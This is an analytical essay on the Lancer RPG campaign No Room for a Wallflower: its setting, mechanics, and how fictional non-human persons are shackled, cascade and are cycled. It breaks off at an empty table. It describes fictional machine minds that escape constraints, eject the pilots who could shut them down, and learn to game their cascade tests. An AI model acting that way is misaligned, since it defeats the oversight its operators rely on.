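# Lancer's No Room for a Wallflower: non-human persons, their constraints and cascade

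## The game Lancer and the campaign on Hercynia

*Lancer* is a science-fiction tabletop role-playing game about the pilots of mechs, armoured walking war machines. Miguel Lopez and Tom Parkinson-Morgan, who now go by Miguel Lopez-Hall and Tom Bloom, wrote it and founded Massif Press to publish it. *No Room for a Wallflower* is the game's first narrative campaign, a prewritten story that a group plays over many sessions. The pilots go to Hercynia, a planet where abandoned military machines are still fighting a war that ended centuries ago. Non-human persons (NHPs), bodiless minds that do the work an AI does in other settings, command those machines. Another NHP governs the colony the pilots have come to defend.

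In a tabletop role-playing game, each player speaks for one character and describes what that character tries to do. Another person, the game master (GM), plays all the other characters and decides what follows from the players' actions. When an outcome is uncertain, the group rolls dice to settle it.

Lopez told The Escapist that the game started on a bike ride with Parkinson-Morgan near East Portland in July 2017. It was a side project until they took it to the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in 2019. More than 8,500 people backed it there, according to Massif Press' *Long Rim Mech #5* (2019).

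### Talking and fighting

Lancer has two almost entirely separate sets of rules. Outside the mechs, play is informal conversation. When the outcome of an action is in doubt, the player rolls a twenty-sided die and adds a bonus for any relevant skill. Roughly, a total of 9 or less is a failure, 10 to 19 is a success, and 20 or more is a striking success.

Once the pilots climb into their mechs, the game becomes a tactical wargame, with turns, a map, cover, weapon ranges and damage to track. In *Building a Future That Is Not Foreclosed Upon*, a 2023 Goonhammer interview, Kai Tave, who designed the campaign's battles, called Lancer "a tactics combat game first and foremost". Most fights have an objective besides destroying the enemy. In one early fight, the pilots have six rounds to get at least two of three engineering vehicles off the map. Damage carries over between fights, because a group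 normally faces two or three before it can fully repair its mechs.

Pilots improve by licence level, which runs from 0 upwards. Each completed mission raises it by one and opens up new mechs and equipment.

### Union and its war

Massif Press sets the game about 15,000 years from now, when an interstellar government called Union unites most of humanity. The campaign opens in 5014u, counted in years from Union's founding. Union has had three governing regimes, called Committees, and the plot depends on the second and third.

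*No Room for a Wallflower* (Lopez and Parkinson-Morgan, 2020) covers this history on pages 14 to 17 and in a glossary on pages 22 and 23. The Second Committee ruled from 2880u to 4591u and was openly imperial. Its ideology, anthrochauvinism, held that humanity had a moral duty to expand across a hostile galaxy and exploit the worlds it found, even if that meant sacrificing non-human life or dissenting human populations. Revolutionaries overthrew the Committee after about thirty years of uprisings and civil war. Their Third Committee has governed since 4600u on three pledges: to meet everyone's material needs, to let no walls stand between worlds, and to hold no human in bondage "through force, labor, or debt". As worded, the last pledge protects only humans. Tave nonetheless described Union to Goonhammer as flawed but well-meaning, with no sinister conspiracy behind it.

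Events on Hercynia helped bring down the Second Committee. Around 4500u, its agents found an intelligent species there, the first humanity had met, and bungled contact. Humans came to call the species Egregorians. They are arthropods with some birdlike features, and they share a collective mind oriented by certain individuals, the Overminds. The war that followed lasted about sixty years, and Union tested the first mechs in it. Union ended the war with the first "total biome kill" (TBK), a combination of weapons and tactics meant to collapse a planet's climate. The TBK nearly exterminated the Egregorians, and nobody in 5014u remembers exactly how it worked. Revolutionaries on Cradle (the setting's name for Earth) took up the war as a slogan.

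In the upheaval, Union abandoned tens of thousands of its personnel and their equipment on Hercynia. Bureaucrats of the falling regime destroyed some of the records and the rest were lost, so within a few generations the public had forgotten the planet. Lopez and Parkinson-Morgan usually place the abandonment five centuries before play begins, though by their own dates it was closer to 450 years, a difference that doesn't affect the plot.

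The people left behind helped the surviving Egregorians recover from near extinction. Their descendants, the Hercynians, now share cities with several hundred thousand Egregorians. Three of these cities, mostly underground, form the Hercynian United Cities. Hivehome is the most important of the three in the campaign.

The equipment left behind had a different future. Among it was Overland/Kingwatcher, an NHP built to run a theatre of war, which lost its constraints during the long isolation and went on producing armies. The Hercynians call its forces the Machine. They consist of old mechs, vehicles and great numbers of subalterns. A subaltern is a robot, usually human-shaped so that it can use tools made for people, and it needs something else to direct it. That can be an NHP or a comp/con, an ordinary computer assistant that imitates a mind without being one. (Massif Press gave the same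 name, Comp/Con, to the free app that players use to build characters.)

Union's survey drones rediscovered the planet in 4943u. The only description found in the files was "Hostile local fauna, TBK". Landmark Colonial, a subsidiary of the luxury and mech manufacturer Smith-Shimano Corpro, bought the right to settle the planet and founded the colony of Evergreen in 4964u. Landmark's board knew that people already lived on Hercynia but hid this from the colonists and from Patience, the NHP that governs them, by filtering their satellite data. Smith-Shimano has its own secret aim of obtaining a living Overmind.

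Well-armed raiders start attacking Evergreen in 5012u, and nobody in the colony can identify them. Some of the militia swear they have seen giant insects. The colony sends out a distress call, and the players' pilots are the nearest help.

### How Act 1 runs

The published book covers Act 1 of the story, from spring to the start of winter 5014u, and takes new pilots from licence level 0 to 5. It has five seasons with one mission in each. It also has 24 numbered "beats", smaller story moments that may be a conversation, a discovery or the lead-in to a fight.

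| Season | Beats | Mission | Licence level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early spring | 1–5 | Bug-Hunt | 1 |
| Late spring | 6–8 | Vigilant Gaze | 2 |
| Early summer | 9–15 | Floodgate | 3 |
| Late summer | 16A or 16B | Last Castle or Rallying Cry | 4 |
| Fall | 17–24 | Split-Knuckle Haymaker | 5 |

The raiders turn out to be Hercynian soldiers, humans with pieces of Egregorian shell lashed to their armour. They want to stop the colony from growing because the colonists might stumble on a nearby entrance to Hivehome. In the first mission, the pilots have time either to guard Evergreen's engineers or to hunt a sniper before they have to leave for a farm surrounded by hundreds of subalterns. These machines answer to Beggar One, the chief general of Overland/Kingwatcher and the main antagonist of the act. In late spring the Hercynians raid the colony's reactors by night and send in a salvaged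 mech from the time of the biome kill. By early summer one of their leaders, Dthall Ordo, has had enough of the raids and calls the pilots directly. She regrets the attacks, which she thinks wasted soldiers her people needed against the Machine.

A group cannot wander far from this line. On page 7, Lopez and Parkinson-Morgan tell GMs that the campaign is by design not a "sandbox", a world that players explore in any order, although they also advise letting players miss scenes and live with the consequences. During the Kickstarter, they had pitched it as "part sandbox, part narrative" in Massif Press' *Long Rim Mech #1* (2019). Tave may have contributed to this change. He told Goonhammer that his job was to arrange story beats that were "all over the place" so that a group could play through them, and to design the battles, which did not yet exist.

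### Clocks

The campaign uses clocks to record most of what players can change. A clock is a circle that the GM draws and divides into segments, usually four to twelve. Events fill the segments, and when the last one is full, whatever the clock stands for happens. Lopez and Parkinson-Morgan borrowed the device from two role-playing games, *Apocalypse World* and *Blades in the Dark*, and explain it on pages 8 and 9.

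Some clocks track a task. A success fills two segments, a striking success three, and a failure one or none. In the book's example, four pilots have to cross a ravine of molten rock, and the clock has six segments. The first three pilots roll 7, 22 and 15, which fill one, three and two segments, so everyone gets across before the fourth has rolled. Other clocks track something larger, such as a war, and the GM fills them as the story develops. The GM fills one segment if the situation has advanced a little, two if it has advanced as normal and three if it has advanced a lot. The pause after a mission is a good time to do this.

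The Machine Horde clock is of this second kind. Its six segments represent the strength and position of the Machine's forces. The GM starts it at 0 in the first mission and may hide it from the players (p. 47). It can first advance at the besieged farm. If the pilots have to retreat, the farmer dies and the GM fills one segment (p. 54), but if they fight their way through to the house, the clock stays at 0. The second mission does not change the clock (p. 63), so under the printed instructions it is at most 1 of 6 after two missions.

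A GM who wants more pressure can also apply the general rule. If the group lost at the farm and the GM judges that the Machine advanced as normal during each of the next two pauses, the clock stands at 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, one short of full. A fuller clock makes it harder for the pilots to act and get away when the fourth mission ends.

A second clock, the Defense of Evergreen, runs beside the first. It has six segments, and the players can see it. Winning the opening fight fills one segment, saving the reactor another, and stopping the salvaged mech before it blows itself up a third. A group that does everything right stands at 3 of 6 after two missions, and pilots can add more by spending their free time on repairs. Losing the reactor erases a segment, and so does letting three or more occupied buildings fall in the last battle. Filling the clock makes it easier for the pilots to act and escape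 from Evergreen at the end of the fourth mission but, despite its name, does not save the colony.

### The choice in late summer

The colony is lost whatever the pilots do. In late summer the story splits into two branches, and a group plays only one. Pilots who stay to defend Evergreen play Last Castle, which has five battles and ends with a beat called "Escape from Evergreen". Pilots who go underground to Hivehome play Rallying Cry, which has three battles and a long visit to the city. Dthall Ordo will not take the pilots to Hivehome while any Hercynian soldiers they have captured remain prisoners. The clock rules on page 47 are written for a mission that ends in an escape, whichever city the pilots are in.

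The branches then rejoin, and page 12 gives one ending for the whole act: Evergreen falls, the Hercynian United Cities go through a dramatic restructuring, and Beggar One dies. The players' choice decides which city they get to know and which disaster they see at first hand, but Lopez and Parkinson-Morgan fixed the fates of the colony's government and the enemy general in advance. Anyone reading the campaign for a view of how such minds might turn out should keep that in mind.

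Afterwards the pilots may leave Hercynia or stay for the later acts. These were meant to introduce Overland/Kingwatcher's other lieutenants and finally Overland/Kingwatcher itself, which remains untouched in the polar tundra in Act 1.

### What exists in print

The book carries a 2020 copyright mark but came out in 2021. In December 2020, Massif Press was still in the final stages of editing. On 2 March 2021, the GM unwarysage wrote in a session log, *No Room For A Wallflower*, that they were running the game from playtest drafts and expected the official release soon. Massif Press released the book on 11 March and announced it in *No Room for a Wallflower now available!* (2021).

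In April 2019 Massif Press promised backers revised versions of Acts I and II, which already circulated as drafts, and a new Act III to conclude the story. Some time after Act 1 appeared, Lopez and Parkinson-Morgan told backers that they were "deferring or suspending production" on the second part and on two other books. EN World's *Lancer RPG Suspends Kickstarter Fulfillment* quotes the announcement and attributes the decision to the pandemic's effect on publishing, Parkinson-Morgan's full-time work on a comic, and Lopez's new job at Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons*. Lopez and Parkinson-Morgan still hoped to release the books at their own pace, and in the 2023 interview with Goonhammer Lopez said, "Part Two is coming."

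It has not come out. In November 2026 the only Wallflower title in Massif Press's online store was Act 1. Massif Press and the comics publisher Dark Horse announced two hardcovers in August 2026, but neither includes Wallflower. Hutton, in *Indie Mech TTRPG Lancer Gets Two New Books in 2027*, reported them as an expansion of the game. According to Dark Horse's *Expand Your Lancer Campaign with Modules and Settings Now in Print*, *Operation Fulcrum Dawn*, due on 16 March 2027, collects two shorter adventures, *Operation Solstice Rain* and *Operation Winter Scar*. The *Setting Guide: Volume 1*, due on 30 March, collects two guides to other regions of space, the Karrakin Trade Baronies and the Long Rim.

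Massif Press has released only Act 1 of the campaign in finished form. Groups that want to continue can improvise or use the draft documents for Acts 2 and 3 that circulate on Pilot NET, the fans' Discord server. Colton Horn, a GM who ran Act 1 to the end, calls those drafts "very basic and sparse" in the review *Colton Horn rated No Room for a Wallflower*. Any account of how Overland/Kingwatcher meets its end comes from those drafts or from a GM's invention.

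## How non-human persons are constrained and how they cascade

Patience and Overland/Kingwatcher are non-human persons (NHPs), minds that humans in Lancer's setting found, copied and put to work. NHPs are conscious, unlike comp/cons, whose imitation of a mind breaks down when something unfamiliar happens. After the Second Committee fell, Union pushed people to stop calling NHPs "artificial intelligences", arguing that nothing about them was artificial. Condit, who interviewed two of the game's designers for Goonhammer, compared an NHP to an AI companion that "could alter the fundamental rules of reality by thinking really weird".

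The official account of NHPs is split between the core rulebook and the campaign's glossary. The rulebook has the main account, with an NHP entry on page 381 and the combat rules much earlier. In the glossary, Lopez and Parkinson-Morgan give NHPs and cascade a short paragraph each (p. 22). They mention caskets and cycling in passing and don't define shackling, so a GM who wants to know what breaks down in a cascade has to go back to the rulebook.

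### The Deimos event

GALSIM, Union's secret forecasting bureau on Mars, works with five machine minds, the Five Voices, which an earlier human civilisation left dormant under the polar ice. They simulate the whole galaxy almost perfectly so that Union can plan ahead. In 2998u, during a routine simulation, they produced an entity nobody had asked for. GALSIM designated it MONIST-1, and it named itself RA. The Five Voices treated it as a god. When their operators asked how they had made it, they said it had spoken itself into existence. The leading theory among Union's experts is that one of the Voices came across MONIST-1 inside a simulation, and because the simulation was so close to perfect, the real universe had to contain MONIST-1 as well.

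Within two years MONIST-1 had taken over the station on Mars's moon Deimos where GALSIM was holding it. It then moved the moon and a crew of thousands out of ordinary space. Union hid the truth from the public. Two years later the moon reappeared above Tharsis Civica, the Martian capital, a city of about six million. Subalterns there attacked crowds, and harbour drones steered ships into the walls of space stations. Within six months machines were in revolt throughout the solar system.

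The revolt ended when MONIST-1 negotiated the First Contact Accords, a treaty with Union. The treaty forbids humans to search for MONIST-1's physical form or to research death or posthuman life. Then the moon vanished again, and the machines immediately went back to normal. Scientists studied these events and learned to travel and communicate through blinkspace, a plane parallel to ordinary space.

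The rulebook gives conflicting dates for the Deimos event. One passage places it in the "twilight years" of the Second Committee, but the detailed chronology dates it to 2998u, only 118 years into a regime that lasted until 4591u. The early date is probably more reliable, since it comes from the detailed chronology and leaves time for blink travel to spread.

NHPs first appeared while MONIST-1 was still new. At GALSIM's Martian facility, a small share of the subalterns began to refuse orders, leave their programmed routes and use words outside their vocabulary. They regarded themselves as individuals. Researchers found that their memory was effectively unlimited, although each could learn only as fast as it had new experiences. They developed personalities by interacting repeatedly with the staff, and when the staff let them meet one another, they solved problems extremely quickly. The Union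 Science Bureau saw how useful they could be and asked GALSIM for a way to contain and direct them. GALSIM found one with the NHPs' help.

A second, larger wave of these entities emerged during the fighting on Mars. A third is under way in the rulebook's present, as scientists induce more to emerge.

### Copies in caskets

Union keeps its original NHPs, the "primes", in vaults on Venus and distributes copies, so hardly anyone meets a prime. To make a copy, engineers reproduce the prime's personality, or something close to it, in a new mind made of folded blinkspace. Union's researchers adapted the first primes into product lines for different kinds of work.

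Copies of one prime develop their own quirks, and each goes by a name that it has chosen or its users have given it. Patience, for example, is a SIDEWALK-J2, a line made for administration. Lopez and Parkinson-Morgan reveal to the GM on page 24 that Landmark installed another SIDEWALK-J2 on one of Hercynia's moons to control what Patience learns from the satellites, so two copies of the same model can evidently work against each other.

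The copy lives in a casket, the nearest thing it has to a body, which holds the folded mind in place and connects it to a mech, a ship or a city. A printer can make a casket almost anywhere, but it can't make the mind. Union also forbids anyone to send NHPs over the omninet, the galaxy's communications network, so somebody has to deliver each one physically. Destroying the casket destroys the NHP unless it has an external backup, an exception that appears in the combat rules but not in the entry on page 381.

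A casket determines where an NHP is and what it can reach, but doesn't constrain what it thinks. Overland/Kingwatcher's casket is still in the polar tundra, long after its occupant freed itself from every limit on its thoughts.

### What the shackles do

Those limits are called shackles, and Union requires them for every NHP in service. GALSIM designed them into the copying process, so each new mind comes with hard-coded measures that stop it from developing "unrestrained consciousness". Lancer's designers also describe shackling as a kind of upbringing, in which long social conditioning gives the NHP an identity. They call it "interpellation", the philosopher Louis Althusser's word for the way a society turns people into subjects by addressing them as subjects. How much of shackling is engineering and how much is education remains vague, perhaps on purpose, since Union guards the details.

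Shackling confines an NHP's thinking to human ideas of logic, cause and time. It leaves the NHP only a fraction of its full intelligence but lets people talk to it. A shackled NHP feels empathy for its pilot and the pilot's allies, holds moral views compatible with theirs and looks for the outcome that serves them best. It generally follows orders, though it discusses them more than a comp/con would.

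Shackled NHPs also don't want to be free. They consider themselves people and serve willingly, and they don't recognise that they are in bondage unless an attack, an injury or some other shock makes them realise it. The designers themselves use the word "bondage", and players still dispute whether shackling is slavery. The NHPs' willingness can't settle that question, because their conditioning produced it.

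### Why the shackles fail

Any NHP left running will eventually think its way out of its shackles. This decay is called cascade, and in the campaign's glossary Lopez and Parkinson-Morgan describe it as slow, natural and traumatic. An NHP can remain very capable while it cascades. They describe Beggar One, the general whose armies besiege the colony, as still cascading.

What goes wrong inside the mind is less certain. According to a footnote to the rulebook's entry, "think themselves out" is the best available description but not a fully accurate one. Among the setting's other machine minds, comp/cons have no consciousness and need no shackles. The Five Voices have enormous power and no shackles, yet they cannot cascade because they cannot reflect on themselves. A Voice hears the commands of a god where a human would experience their own train of thought. An NHP can reflect, and it keeps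 learning from whatever happens to it. This suggests that experience weakens the shackles, because the more an NHP has lived through, the harder it becomes to fit everything into a human frame.

An NHP's schedule for cascade follows subjective time, the years as the NHP lives them. Aboard a ship near the speed of light, where ten years may pass outside for every one on board, only the year on board counts. This puzzles Union's own scientists, though it is what one would expect if experience causes the damage.

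The remedy is cycling, which resets an NHP to its "birth" settings, usually every five to ten subjective years, depending on the product line. It almost never fails when done on schedule. Union registers every NHP and requires the NHP's users to log each reset. An annual test checks whether the next reset date needs to change. Examiners should do the test in person if they can, but they do most tests over the omninet. The test is named after Balwinder Kaur and Arthur Bolaño, two of the first researchers to work with MONIST-1. Apparitions of the two researchers later delivered MONIST-1's demands to Union.

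The entry on page 381 doesn't list what the NHP loses. But an NHP develops its own personality in those years, and a return to birth settings must undo at least part of it. If the reset is complete, a captain who has worked with the same NHP for nine years gets back a stranger, though its voice is familiar. People who rely on an NHP therefore have a reason to put off cycling besides the inconvenience.

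Regular resets also require someone to carry them out. At the usual interval, Patience would have been due for five to ten resets in fifty years at Evergreen, while Overland/Kingwatcher, alone for about 450 years, missed between 45 and 90.

### What an unshackled mind is like

Cascade ends when the shackles have decayed too far to keep the NHP's thinking humanlike. The NHP is then unshackled. It may look and sound much as it did before, but the rulebook describes what lies underneath as an "utterly alien subjectivity" that disregards human logic and even basic cause and effect. What it now knows matters more than whether it remembers its former life. Humans can't understand it, and it understands human morality and time no better. It can speak to people if it wants to.

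Travellers on Hercynia tell of a region near the pole where a walk that takes several hours in one direction takes ten minutes in the other. Lopez and Parkinson-Morgan offer GMs this rumour as a hint of Overland/Kingwatcher's presence (p. 21). It gives some idea of what ignoring cause and effect might mean in practice.

The rules for Technophile, a talent for pilots who work closely with NHPs, suggest that unshackled NHPs are normally indifferent to people rather than hostile by nature. At the talent's highest rank, cascading and unshackled NHPs "no longer view you with indifference", as long as the pilot's own NHP vouches for the pilot. Indifference is still dangerous in a mind that controls a city's transport or an army, and Union regards NHPs as a grave danger justified by their usefulness. The machine attacks on people on Mars are weaker evidence of hostility than they may seem, because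 they stopped the moment MONIST-1 left.

The claim that such minds are unknowable is harder to reconcile with the rest of the fiction. The first entities had no shackles, yet they talked to researchers, developed personalities and helped to design their own containment. The entities may have understood humans better than the theory allows, or the researchers may only have thought they understood the entities. Overland/Kingwatcher poses a similar problem. Its army aims to finish the Second Committee's war by wiping out "hostile" life, a goal any human general of that regime would have recognised.

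### Cascade on the battlefield

In a fight, an NHP is a piece of equipment with the AI tag, a label for systems that follow certain special rules. A mech can normally carry only one such system. The pilot may hand over the controls at the start of a turn. The NHP then has its own set of actions and can move the mech and fire its weapons while the pilot does something else, such as climbing out to use a computer terminal. It can't use the pilot's talents. The pilot may take the controls back at the start of a later turn if they are inside the mech. Karidyas, a fan who maintains an online rules reference, notes that the player decides what the NHP does while it has control.

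Serious damage can end this arrangement. A player's mech usually has four points of structure and four of stress, which measure how much damage the mech and its reactor can survive. When the mech runs out of hit points, it loses a point of structure, the player rolls to find out what broke, and the hit points then refill. When the mech takes more heat than it can hold, it loses a point of stress and the player makes a similar roll for the reactor.

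If an NHP is on board, each of these checks also requires rolling a twenty-sided die. On a 1, the NHP cascades, whether it or the pilot was at the controls. Comp/cons are exempt, although they also have the AI tag.

One hit can lead to several rolls. Suppose a mech with 12 hit points takes 26 damage after armour. The first 12 points remove one structure, the next 12 remove another, and the last 2 come off its refilled hit points. The player makes two structure checks, each with a cascade roll.

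Each roll has a 19 in 20 chance of being safe, so the chance of at least one cascade in *n* rolls is 1 − (19/20)ⁿ.

| Cascade rolls | Chance of no cascade | Chance of at least one cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 73.5% | 26.5% |

A standard mech can face at most six cascade rolls and keep going without repairs. It can lose three points of structure and three of stress, but losing the fourth point of structure destroys it and losing the fourth point of stress sets off a reactor meltdown. Even after all six rolls, there is nearly a three in four chance that its NHP has not cascaded. But if four mechs with NHPs make three rolls each, the chance that at least one NHP cascades is 46%.

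When an NHP starts to cascade, it immediately seizes the mech, and the GM takes over from the player. The NHP now has its own plans. It may ignore the pilot, overrule them, try to get them out of the way or do something that makes no sense to a human. Karidyas adds that it may even be helpful, depending on its personality. At this stage the NHP is still only cascading, and the pilot can bring it back.

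The only way to return the NHP to normal is to Shut Down, which is also the only action left to a pilot inside the mech. This switches the whole mech off, clears its heat and protects it from hacking, but the mech can't move or defend itself until the pilot starts it again. Shutting down takes half of a turn's normal actions and starting up takes all of them, so the pilot has to wait until their next turn to restart it. Until then the mech is easy to hit, and it automatically fails any attempt to dodge an explosion or withstand a blow.

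If a pilot has the highest rank of Technophile, NHPs in their mech do not cascade unless the pilot chooses to let them.

### Age and damage

"Cascade" refers to both a gradual decay over years and a sudden accident. An NHP cycled in spring 5014u would not normally be due for another reset until 5019u at the earliest, more than four years after Act 1 ends. But if its mech makes three cascade rolls in each of the act's five missions, it has a 54% chance of cascading at least once before winter.

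The rulebook partly reconciles them. According to another footnote to the main entry, a sudden, traumatic invasion of an NHP's systems can also start a cascade, by a mechanism Union's researchers have yet to work out. The combat rules explain a roll of 1 in similar terms, as a violent impact on the casket or an intrusion of hostile code. These passages fit the idea that a shock can make an NHP aware of its bondage. Damage, like age, can thus cause a cascade.

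This works better for enemy fire than for heat, because a pilot can overheat a mech by pushing it too hard, with no enemy involved, and still has to make the roll.

In the combat rules, the chance of a cascade also doesn't depend on how long ago the NHP was cycled, so one that is years overdue is exactly as likely to cascade in a fight as one cycled yesterday. Shut Down returns an NHP to its "base state", which sounds a lot like the "birth" settings of cycling, but the combat rules mention no loss of memory or personality. The most sensible reading is that Shut Down only stops a cascade that has barely begun, because Union would have little need for its schedules and annual tests if shutting down a mech did everything that cycling does. The combat rules set no limit on how long the pilot has before the NHP becomes unshackled, so the GM decides.

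This is a reasonable compromise for a tactical game, because a complication that threatens one fight is easier to play than one that builds up over a decade. Other writers have tried to fill the gaps. *Legionnaire* (Stark, 2023), a supplement, has short passages on shackling, cascade and cycling, and *Prototype Pattern Groups*, a collection of extra enemies, includes optional rules for AI cascade.

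## How players argue about these minds and rewrite the rules

Lancer's designers have never ruled on whether shackling is wrong. In the 2023 Goonhammer interview, Condit pointed out that shackling turns an alien mind into one that approves of having been shackled, and asked how anyone could know whether it was right. Designer Kai Tave, who wrote none of the NHP material, asked whether shackling was good, bad or necessary, but didn't answer. Fellow designer Miguel Lopez said he had started with how he wanted NHPs to look, then written many possible explanations. He sometimes has an answer in mind but keeps it to himself, because whatever he reveals becomes canon and overrides what a group has worked out in its own game.

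That leaves the argument to the players. Rascal's *Lancer is a brain worm, and 50,000 people have it* reports that the fan server Pilot NET has more than 58,000 members. The figure measures interest in the game, and nothing shows how those members divide over NHPs.

### Slavery, containment or the making of a person

The charge of slavery starts from Union's third pillar, its pledge to hold no human in bondage. NHPs aren't human, so Union can shackle them without breaking the pledge. But Union also insists on calling them persons, so either the pledge is too narrow or "person" means very little in Union's law.

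In *Legionnaire*, Stark makes the omission a deliberate compromise. The pillars were older than NHPs. When the Third Committee readopted the pillars, personhood was hard to define, and Union's cities, laboratories and fleets already depended on NHPs. Stark credits the word "shackles" to the philosopher Ngata, who coined it to accuse Union of breaking the spirit of the third pillar.

Stark also gives the activists three arguments, all from a pamphleteer called OMETEOTL. The first is that anyone with power over an NHP can threaten to reset it, so even a real friendship between pilot and NHP is unequal. Another is that the Second Committee called the arrangement necessary when it was merely convenient, and Union then came to depend on it. The last is that a life has value beyond its usefulness, and an NHP can realise that value only by making its own choices. The first argument is the hardest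 to answer from the official text, because it holds however strange an unshackled mind turns out to be.

The official text also offers plenty of support for containment, from the machine revolt on Mars to the armies on Hercynia. In a forum exchange, one player took the case further, arguing that an unshackled NHP is as far beyond human understanding as God, so forcing it back into shackles is less like defeating an enemy than like harnessing terrain. Another player asked whether it was kinder to kill such a being or to lobotomise it and put it to work, and objected that the argument seemed to abandon ethics for any mind greater than a human one.

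The rulebook contradicts the first player because it treats NHPs as conscious, unlike terrain. The same player assumed that an NHP could go in and out of its shackles without lasting harm, but the campaign's glossary calls cascade traumatic. Containment may still be necessary, but a player can consistently believe that it is also slavery.

Stark adds a case about how tight the shackles need to be. In 4997u, unknown people leaked the engineering files for ASURA, a line of military NHPs made by the arms manufacturer Harrison Armory. In one memo, an engineer worried that the company could get tolerable performance only by limiting the NHP's mind to the point of "complete stupefaction". Activists called this a "digital lobotomy" done to create a saleable product. The company replied that the memo was hyperbolic and out of context. If the activists are right, some of the shackling is there to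 make the product sell, and public safety can't justify that part.

The remaining view is that shackles make an NHP the person it is. Lopez came close to this when he told Goonhammer that shackling keeps an NHP working as a person, or at least as something humans would call one. Another poster in the forum exchange wrote that shackled NHPs are born through their shackles and regard losing them as death. Stark attributes a version of this view to a small school of "antiliberationists", who hold that shackling destroys one mind and unshackling destroys another. They would stop people capturing new minds but leave existing ones shackled.

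This view fits the copies well, because a copy is shackled from the start and has no earlier, free self to go back to. But it doesn't fit the first NHPs, who had personalities before anyone shackled them. So shackles may make Patience who Patience is, but they can't be what makes NHPs persons in general. The view is also awkward for Union, because anyone who thinks the shackled personality deserves to survive should object to resetting it every five or ten years.

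### Madness, death or liberation

Players' views of cascade depend largely on their views of shackles. Those who think shackles create the person see cascade as a death, while those who think shackles imprison a person see it as an escape. Both sides can cite Stark's cascading NHPs, who describe "expansion" and "revelation", often together with "terror" and "a lack of control". Some of them welcome the change.

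Stark also separates freedom from cascade, which the official account never quite does. A "Free Deimosian" is any NHP that no human directs or forcibly resets. It may keep some or all of its shackles, replace them with another anchor for its thinking or, rarely, have none. An activist can therefore want an NHP freed without wanting it to cascade, and Stark's activists disagree sharply about which of these conditions counts as freedom.

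Stark warns GMs against treating cascading NHPs as "unthinking monsters", although madness is the easiest reading to play in the middle of a fight, when a GM has to decide quickly what the NHP does. In the early stages, nearly all of them want to survive and escape control. Trying to get rid of the pilot is therefore sensible, since the pilot is the only person on board who can shut the NHP down. Under Stark's rule for this, the NHP uses an action to eject the pilot, who can roll to stay in the cockpit.

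### Whether NHPs are AI

Union says NHPs are not artificial, but the designers talk about them more loosely. Lopez told Goonhammer that he and Tom Parkinson-Morgan wanted "the AI, or an AI-like thing" in the game, but not a friendly glowing hologram like Cortana from the *Halo* video games. Tave remembered Parkinson-Morgan describing the idea as "AI-adjacent".

Players' descriptions of NHPs are no more consistent. SniperGuy, in *[Lancer] Mud and Lasers*, a forum thread from 2019 and 2020, introduced NHPs to newcomers as robots that "aren't AI so much as fragments of a machine intelligence", but later called the NHP in charge of a colony "An AI owned by the corporation". Charlot Shaw, the GM who posts as unwarysage, settled on "a sapient hyper object filtered into a human-relevant subjectivity", which is closer to the official account but harder to explain to a new player.

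Stark finds the weak point in Union's claim that NHPs are not artificial. Nobody built the first two waves of NHPs, but scientists grow the third from existing code. In a short scene in *Legionnaire*, a researcher tells an NHP that it is artificial because the researcher built and programmed the machines that hold it. The NHP answers, "I was before you willed me." Stark's specialists mostly side with the NHP and compare their work to raising flowers from seed. In Stark's version, the great majority of military NHPs in the field belong to the third wave, so Union's claim is most questionable for the kind of NHP that pilots usually carry.

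None of these writers and players compares NHPs with real AI systems in detail or mentions alignment research. The player who likened NHPs to terrain comes closest, quipping that being a cute ship's assistant doesn't make an NHP sentient on a human scale, just as the microchips in an Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, don't make sand sentient.

### What *Legionnaire* changes

*Legionnaire* has become the closest thing to a standard reference on NHPs. Rascal reports that everyone "more or less treats" it as canon. Lopez called it "technically not canon" but told Goonhammer's readers that he loved it and recommended it to anyone interested in the philosophy and politics of NHPs.

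Much of what Stark adds fills gaps in the official account. In *Legionnaire*, shackles are a system of parts that support one another. When one fails, it strains others, which fail in turn. This explains the name "cascade" and how a hit to the casket can start the same process as years of experience.

Stark divides cycling into two kinds. Soft cycling resets the casket's software and leaves the NHP's memory and personality mostly intact, but it is only a temporary measure. Hard cycling returns the NHP to its initial state and usually erases its memories, though technicians sometimes give it a cleaned-up backup afterwards. Some activists call hard cycling killing. Pilots whose NHP cascades in battle are supposed to shut down the mech, "fast-cycle" the system and deal with the consequences later. If fast-cycling is a form of soft cycling, that would explain why an NHP can still know its pilot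 after a shutdown in mid-battle.

An NHP can also lie dormant, apparently without experiencing anything, and its shackles don't decay while it does. In theory, it can put itself into this state in an emergency, and some have done so after a ship lost its entire crew or a disaster struck a colony. NHPs that have little contact with humans are more likely to cascade early. By these rules, Overland/Kingwatcher's isolation would have sped up its cascade, but it could perhaps have stayed dormant for all 450 years.

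The annual tests are less reassuring in *Legionnaire* than in the rulebook. They are designed to miss as few cascading NHPs as possible, so they produce many false alarms. A few NHPs learn to recognise or predict the tests and change their behaviour to get a better result. Specialists then turn to adversarial tests, which try to trick the NHP into a mistake. They look for a mind that has developed beyond its limits. They also look for one whose conditioning seems to have improved more than it should, since that suggests it is hiding something. These tests can damage the NHP's trust in the tester and even make a cascade worse, so specialists use them only when they already have reason to worry.

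Stark departs furthest from the official account over "autognosis", an NHP's knowledge of its own shackled state. Officially, shackled NHPs don't recognise their bondage unless some shock reveals it. Most of Stark's NHPs know that their existence depends on their conditioning and that cascade and unshackling can happen, but they can't imagine unshackled experience, and they fear cascade as a loss of self. Early researchers had tried to keep NHPs ignorant of their shackles, but ignorant NHPs were more likely to find ways around them. Limited self-knowledge made the shackles more stable.

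This makes an NHP's consent worth a little more than in the official account, because the NHP has some idea of what it is agreeing to. But its consent is still poor evidence. Most of Stark's NHPs say they are satisfied, but those that ask for freedom usually get cycled, so, as Ngata points out, NHPs have a strong reason not to complain.

### Rules for a mind coming apart

The core rules give the GM control of a cascading NHP but little guidance on what to do with it. For the slow kind of cascade, Stark offers twenty "burdens", which a GM can choose or roll for. An NHP might lose track of the order of events, become absorbed in grains of sand or put all its effort into pretending to be normal. It can recover by taking time to reflect, reconnecting with the people around it or partly resetting itself. For cascade in battle, Stark gives each official NHP line its own priority, in addition to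 survival and freedom from control.

Chartopia's *LANCER// Cascading NHP*, a free online table, takes a more slapstick approach. It covers nine types of NHP and has 23 results in all. A comparison of four types shows how far it differs from *Legionnaire*:

| NHP line | Chartopia's results | Stark's version |
|---|---|---|
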